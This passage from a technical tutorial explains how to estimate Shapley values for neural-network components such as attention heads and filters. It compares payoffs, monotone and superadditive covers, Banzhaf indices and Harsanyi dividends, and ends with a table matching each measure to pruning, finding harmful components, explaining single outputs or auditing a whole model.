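2. **Remove the component alone from the complete network.** Use examples that played no part in the estimate. If performance drops, as it does for component C, the network needs the component as it stands. If nothing changes, the component may be useless, or another may be covering for it.
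3. **Estimate the value again.** Draw new orders and new examples, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the number of components tested.
4. **Separate the contributions by coalition size.** Harm that appears only when half of the network is missing matters little to someone who plans to delete three heads.
5. **Change the stand-in.** Compare zeros with means, or with averages over suitable control inputs. For a decision about deletion, zeroing in the complete network is the relevant test, because deletion does the same thing. A claim about what the component computes should hold for more than one stand-in.
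6. **Change the payoff and the data.** Measure both accuracy and loss, and include ordinary data as well as the narrow task. Report languages, classes or groups of people separately, since an average can conceal a component that helps one of them.
7. **Look for what the component restrains.** Remove the components whose outputs it opposes and measure its contribution again. If the harm disappears along with them, it may be a suppressing component, and its effect on confidence and on ordinary data deserves particular attention.
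8. **Test sets of components as sets.** Before deleting several components with negative values, remove them together and compare the result with random sets of the same size from the same layers. In Held and Yang's Chinese experiment, this kind of comparison showed that two fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads they removed.

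## Payoffs and measures that avoid some of these problems

Some of those checks become unnecessary with a different payoff, and others with a different way of averaging the marginal contributions. Changing the payoff defines a new game, but the Shapley value still satisfies the same four axioms. Changing the average keeps the measured payoffs but gives up at least one axiom, usually efficiency.

### Graded payoffs

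A graded payoff counts the changes in confidence that accuracy ignores. The table shows this for the two components discussed earlier, where one raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.95 and the other raises it from 0.49 to 0.51. Each component has the same effect on every example and in every coalition, so the entries are also Shapley values.

| Payoff | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
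|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Log-probability (nats) | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Log-odds | 2.54 | 0.08 |

All four payoffs are averages over examples, so additivity still lets researchers average single-example values over a test set.

The average log-probability of the right answer is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so it gives the same Shapley values as the reduction in loss and has the same unlimited penalty for confident mistakes. The probability itself stays between 0 and 1. Its average is the chance that the network answers correctly when it samples from its output probabilities, which makes it a natural payoff for systems that sample their answers.

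Another option is to use the logit of the correct class as the payoff. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) suggest the network's output for the correct class on a single input, minus the same output with every input variable masked. Their players are input variables, but the payoff works for components too. If the output is a logit, a component that adds 5 to every logit has a Shapley value of 5 even though it changes no probability.

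Using the margin (the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's) as the payoff avoids this. With two classes, the margin equals the log-odds, so the two components from the earlier example that each add 1 to the log-odds have Shapley values of exactly 1 on both images. They no longer look complementary or redundant, while real backups still correctly look redundant.

If the wrong answer is fixed in advance, the margin is the difference between two outputs, so its Shapley values can be found by subtracting the output-level contributions of Dixit and colleagues. If the wrong answer is whichever one scores highest, it can change from one coalition to the next, so the Shapley values have to be computed separately with the margin as the payoff.

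Margins have no upper bound, so a few easy examples can dominate the average. A network with a margin of 10 on one example and −1 on nine others has a mean margin of 0.1 and an accuracy of 10 percent. Margins are also not monotone, since adding a component can lower them. The suppressing head in GPT-2-small lowers the margin between "Mary" and "John" without changing the model's first choice, so a margin payoff can reveal harm that doesn't show up in accuracy.

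Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of one attention head among its queries, keys and value vectors. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the value vectors determine what it passes on. Each of these three players carries information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, so there are only eight combinations. The three shares add up to the head's importance.

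### The monotone and superadditive covers

A cover replaces each payoff with the best that the coalition's members could achieve under some more generous rule. In the monotone cover, a coalition may leave members idle, so it is worth as much as its best subset:

$$v^{*}(S) = \max_{T \subseteq S} v(T).$$

In the superadditive cover, a coalition may split into separate groups and add up their payoffs:

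$$\hat v(S) = \max_{P} \sum_{T \in P} v(T),$$

where $P$ runs over all the ways of dividing $S$ into groups. The three-component example changes as follows.

| | Original payoff | Monotone cover | Superadditive cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A, C or B, C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
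| Shapley value of A and of B | 0.192 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Shapley value of C | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0 |

Under the monotone cover, C no longer lowers the payoff when it joins A or B alone, because each pair gets the payoff of its best subset, which can exclude C. Only C's gain of 0.05 in the complete network counts, so its Shapley value is a third of that, or 0.017. The values of A and B fall because each was previously credited with reversing the harm C did to the other.

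These values measure how much a component adds when someone can always switch off the harmful ones. They don't help find the harmful ones. If a component lowers the payoff of every coalition it joins, the best subset never includes it, so it becomes a null player and gets zero.

Some payoffs are monotone by design, meaning that adding a player never lowers them, so there are no harmful contributions to hide. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) defines the payoff for a set of input features as the largest change in a model's output that altering those features could cause. Adding a feature to the set still allows every earlier change, so the payoff can't fall. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) uses a monotone payoff to score points in a summary of a dataset's shape. These scores can't be negative, so any negative value that appears after a linear model is trained on the summaries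 must come from the model's coefficients.

The work needed to compute the monotone cover depends on how many payoffs are known. For the 12 layers of GPT-2-small, a researcher who has measured all 4,096 coalitions can compute the cover with about 25,000 comparisons and no further model runs. This is infeasible for attention heads, because a coalition of 72 heads has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ subsets. Searching only some of those subsets gives a lower bound on the true maximum payoff among them all.

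Picking the subnetwork with the highest measured accuracy tends to favor subnetworks that did well on the test examples by chance. If 100 subnetworks are equally accurate and their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.05 more accurate than it is.

*Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (2023) describes a way to fill in missing payoffs that takes less computation. The lower limit for a missing payoff is the highest payoff measured for any of the coalition's subsets, and the upper limit is the lowest payoff measured for any of its supersets. The method requires the measured payoffs to be monotone, meaning that adding a component never lowers the payoff. No monotone game fits a network in which A has a payoff of 0.20 and A with C has a payoff of 0.05, so a monotone cover for accuracy has to overwrite some of the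 measurements.

The superadditive cover has a different origin. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) considers players who own parts of a transport network. Player 1 alone can earn 3, players 2 and 3 together can earn 4, and all three as one group can earn only 6. If player 1 operates separately from players 2 and 3, the two groups can move two goods at once and earn 7 in total, so a planner should divide 7 among the three players.

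A network that gives one answer per image can't add together the payoffs of groups working separately. The cover assigns A and B a joint payoff of 0.40, which means an accuracy of 0.90, although no subnetwork in the example exceeds 0.85. For the redundant components P and Q, it gives $0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80$ above a baseline of 0.50, or an accuracy of 130 percent. The cover makes sense only for payoffs that add up when the groups work separately, such as the number of images several devices can process in an hour.

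Béal and colleagues also prove that no additive rule can always divide this larger total. With three or more players, no rule that always divides it can satisfy Young's strong monotonicity either. Similarly, for the monotone cover, no additive rule can always divide the payoff of the best subnetwork. Under either cover, a component's value for a test set may differ from the average of its values for the individual images, so hospitals could no longer combine their separate results.

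A milder variant from the same paper raises only the payoff of the complete coalition and shares the surplus equally. In the example, each component gains 0.017, which brings C to −0.017. C's harm is still visible, but the variant still distributes a payoff of 0.40, which the network never achieves.

### Retraining each coalition

Retraining each subnetwork also gives a monotone payoff, at least in theory. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) proves this for input features. Adding features can't raise a model's lowest possible training error, because the model can give them zero weight. The same argument applies to neurons, since a larger subnetwork can copy a smaller one by setting the added neuron's outgoing weights to zero.

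Stier proposes a payoff of this kind for architecture search. The players are parts of an architecture, and a coalition's payoff is the lowest training loss that its sub-architecture can reach. He also sketches a game whose players are whole architectures, in which a coalition's payoff is based on the lowest loss of any member. Adding an architecture can't raise that minimum, so this payoff is also monotone once the sign is reversed. He leaves comparing the two games to future work.

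The proof concerns the lowest achievable loss, but training often stops at a higher one. A network with an extra neuron may end with a higher loss than the smaller network because of an unlucky initialization. One could start the larger network from the smaller one's trained weights, set the new neuron's outgoing weights to zero, and keep the best weights found. The training loss then can't rise as neurons are added. But a coalition's loss would depend on the order in which its neurons were added, and the game needs one payoff per coalition.

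The proof also doesn't apply to test error. An extra component can help the network memorize its training examples but make the network worse on new ones.

Retraining doesn't make the payoff superadditive, because even perfect training doesn't remove redundancy. It also gives interchangeable neurons equal values, so it is more useful for deciding what to build than for studying an existing network.

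### Separate averages for help and harm

A researcher can instead keep accuracy as the payoff and report two averages for each component. The first is the average of its marginal contributions, with negative contributions counted as zero. The second is the average size of its negative contributions, with positive contributions counted as zero. The Shapley value is the first average minus the second.

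For C, the two averages are 0.017 and 0.050. The averages also distinguish a null player from the earlier component whose gains and losses of 0.20 cancel out. Both averages are 0 for the null player and 0.10 for that component.

*Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) treats training examples as the players and the accuracy of a model trained on them as the payoff. It compares three ways of handling negative contributions: keeping them, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. C would score −0.033, 0.017 and 0.067 respectively. In experiments on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the absolute version was the best guide to the importance of training examples. This is thin evidence for network components, but the same reasoning may apply to them. If importance means influence in either direction, harm should count towards it.

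Both alternatives violate efficiency, because their scores need not add up to the total being divided. In the three-component example that total is 0.35, but the clipped scores add up to 0.40 and the absolute scores to 0.45.

Absolute scores also count random variation as importance. If a component's contributions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, its Shapley value is zero but its absolute score is about 0.016. That is more than four times the average value per head of roughly 0.0035 in Held and Yang's English task. Reporting help and harm separately biases each figure in the same way, but the difference between them is still an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value.

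### Values by coalition size

Reporting a component's mean contribution at each coalition size, before averaging these means into the Shapley value, shows where help and harm occur.

| Other components working | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds on average | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| C adds on average | 0 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Permutation sampling gives this table without any further runs, but each entry is estimated from few samples. With 1,540 orders of 144 heads, each head joins a coalition of a given size only about 11 times. Grouping the sizes into a few bands makes the estimates less noisy.

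The Banzhaf index weights the same means differently, as if each other component were included with probability one half. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues generalize it by including each one with probability $d$. For C, this biased index is

$$\beta_d(C) = -0.15 \cdot 2d(1-d) + 0.05\,d^2.$$

At $d = 0.5$, $\beta_d$ is −0.063, the ordinary Banzhaf index. It crosses zero at $d = 6/7$ and reaches 0.05, the leave-one-out effect, at $d = 1$. Averaging $\beta_d$ uniformly over $d$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, −0.033, which is appropriate when we have no idea how much of the network will remain.

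In a large network, the ordinary Banzhaf index is a bad choice. For Inception-v3, about 99 percent of coalitions contain between 49 and 51 percent of the other filters. The network breaks down after losing about a tenth of its filters, so nearly every measurement would come from a broken subnetwork. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues found that the ordinary index did badly when they ranked LeNet5's neurons only once, and they concluded that coalitions of about half the neurons are of little use for measuring a neuron's real influence.

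To choose $d$, they kept a random share $1-q$ of the neurons, dropped each survivor with probability $p$, and measured the variance of the network's output over many such trials. With $p = q$, the variance in LeNet5 peaked when both were 0.775, so they set $d$ to 0.225. Only about 5 percent of the neurons remained at that peak, because the two rounds of removal compound. The procedure is an indirect heuristic for a good target size. If an engineer already knows how small the network has to be, that size is a more obvious choice for $d$.

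Adamczewski and colleagues treat leave-one-out pruning as a special case of a broader Shapley framework. It needs the least computation of these measures, with one run per component and one for the complete network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an attention head. Under idealized conditions, the estimate is proportional to the average squared size of the head's output. In practice, this relationship can fail because a large output has no effect if later layers don't use it. Even an exact leave-one-out effect doesn't account for backup components, which can take over when another component is removed.

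### Interactions and Harsanyi dividends

Any score with one number per component leaves out which components work together. The coefficients $c_R$ from the uniqueness proof fill this gap. They are called Harsanyi dividends, and one can compute them from the smallest coalitions upwards:

$$c_S = v(S) - \sum_{L \subsetneq S} c_L.$$

In the example, C's Shapley value is the sum of its own dividend of 0, half of the −0.15 dividend for its pair with A, half of the −0.15 dividend for its pair with B, and a third of the 0.35 dividend for the full set.

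$$\phi_C = 0 - \frac{0.15}{2} - \frac{0.15}{2} + \frac{0.35}{3} \approx -0.033.$$

Chen and colleagues interpret a dividend as the effect of a pattern that requires all its parts. For example, an eye, a nose and a mouth might together raise the score for a face, and masking any one removes that effect. They design a network in which each internal unit responds only when all the inputs it depends on are present. Dividing each unit's weighted output equally among those inputs then gives exact Shapley values in a single pass. The method works only for networks built this way, and it gives Shapley values for inputs, not components.

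Dividends can be misleading when components are redundant. If any one of three components is enough for the full gain of 0.40, each component has a dividend of 0.40, each pair has −0.40 and the three together have +0.40. The last dividend corrects for subtracting the overlaps too often and is not evidence of three-way cooperation.

With $n$ components there are $2^n - 1$ dividends, so researchers usually compute them only for groups of up to two or three components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT-base and TinyLlama, using 500 mathematical word problems. Its payoff is entropy, a measure of how varied the heads' attention patterns are. For pruning, it scores each head by its own dividend plus half the sum of its pair dividends, then removes the lowest-scoring heads.

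Cutting the sum off at pairs can distort it badly. In the three-component example, the scores would be 0.075 each for A and B and −0.15 for C, which add up to 0 instead of 0.35. The distortion is worse when components are redundant. If the 12 heads of a layer all follow the same pattern, with an entropy of 1 bit, their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so each head has a Shapley value of 1/12 but a truncated score of $1 - 11/2 = -4.5$. Entropy also doesn't measure performance, since a head can attend in varied ways and contribute nothing to the answer.

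A pairwise interaction index averages over the other components instead of ignoring them. For components $i$ and $j$, it is the weighted average, over coalitions $S$ without either, of

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

A and C have an interaction of −0.15 without B and 0.20 with B. If every coalition size gets equal weight, as in the Shapley value, the average is 0.025. So this index can hide a change of sign, just as the Shapley value does.

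For a large network, it is more practical to measure interactions by removing two components together from the complete network and subtracting their separate leave-one-out effects from the joint drop. P and Q give $0.40 - 0 - 0 = 0.40$, which shows that they are backups for each other. Doing this for all pairs of 144 heads takes about 10,400 runs, as many as 73 random orders. It would miss larger groups, such as three heads that only fail when several backups fail too. The 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 form 148 million pairs, so one would have to choose a few candidates first.

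### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Payoff | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | performance on the intended task | leave-one-out effect for one part; biased Banzhaf index or repeated Shapley ranking for many |
| Finding harmful parts | accuracy and loss on the data where harm is suspected | separate help and harm, then removal from the complete network |
| Explaining one output | margin or log-probability of that output | Shapley values, with dividends if there are few players |
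| Auditing a whole model | several payoffs, split by class or group | Shapley values by coalition size, with interactions for selected pairs |

For pruning LeNet5, the biased index worked better with a single ranking and the Shapley value worked better with repeated rankings. In large networks the estimates become noisy, and weight size did slightly better on AlexNet, so a ranking that takes little compute should be the first thing to try there.

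Finding harmful components requires a payoff that can fall when a component is added. Covers and idealized retraining both remove these drops. Separate averages are a good way to choose which components to examine with the removal tests described earlier.

Accuracy is too coarse to explain a single output. A margin shows how strongly each component favored the answer over a named alternative, and efficiency is useful here because it makes the components' shares add up to the whole difference in margin between the complete and empty networks. The choice of alternative matters as much as the choice of measure. A component that only suppresses "John" would help explain why the network chose "Mary" over "John", but not why it chose "Mary" over a name outside the sentence.

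The Shapley value's even weighting of coalition sizes is easiest to justify in an audit, which doesn't serve a single decision. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat the top-ranked parts in one ranking as the set that matters. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues found that their method and selection by weight size kept quite different neurons in AlexNet at similar accuracy. If the auditor records every output of each sampled subnetwork, they can compute accuracy, loss and margins for every group from the same runs, so comparing payoffs takes little beyond extra storage.
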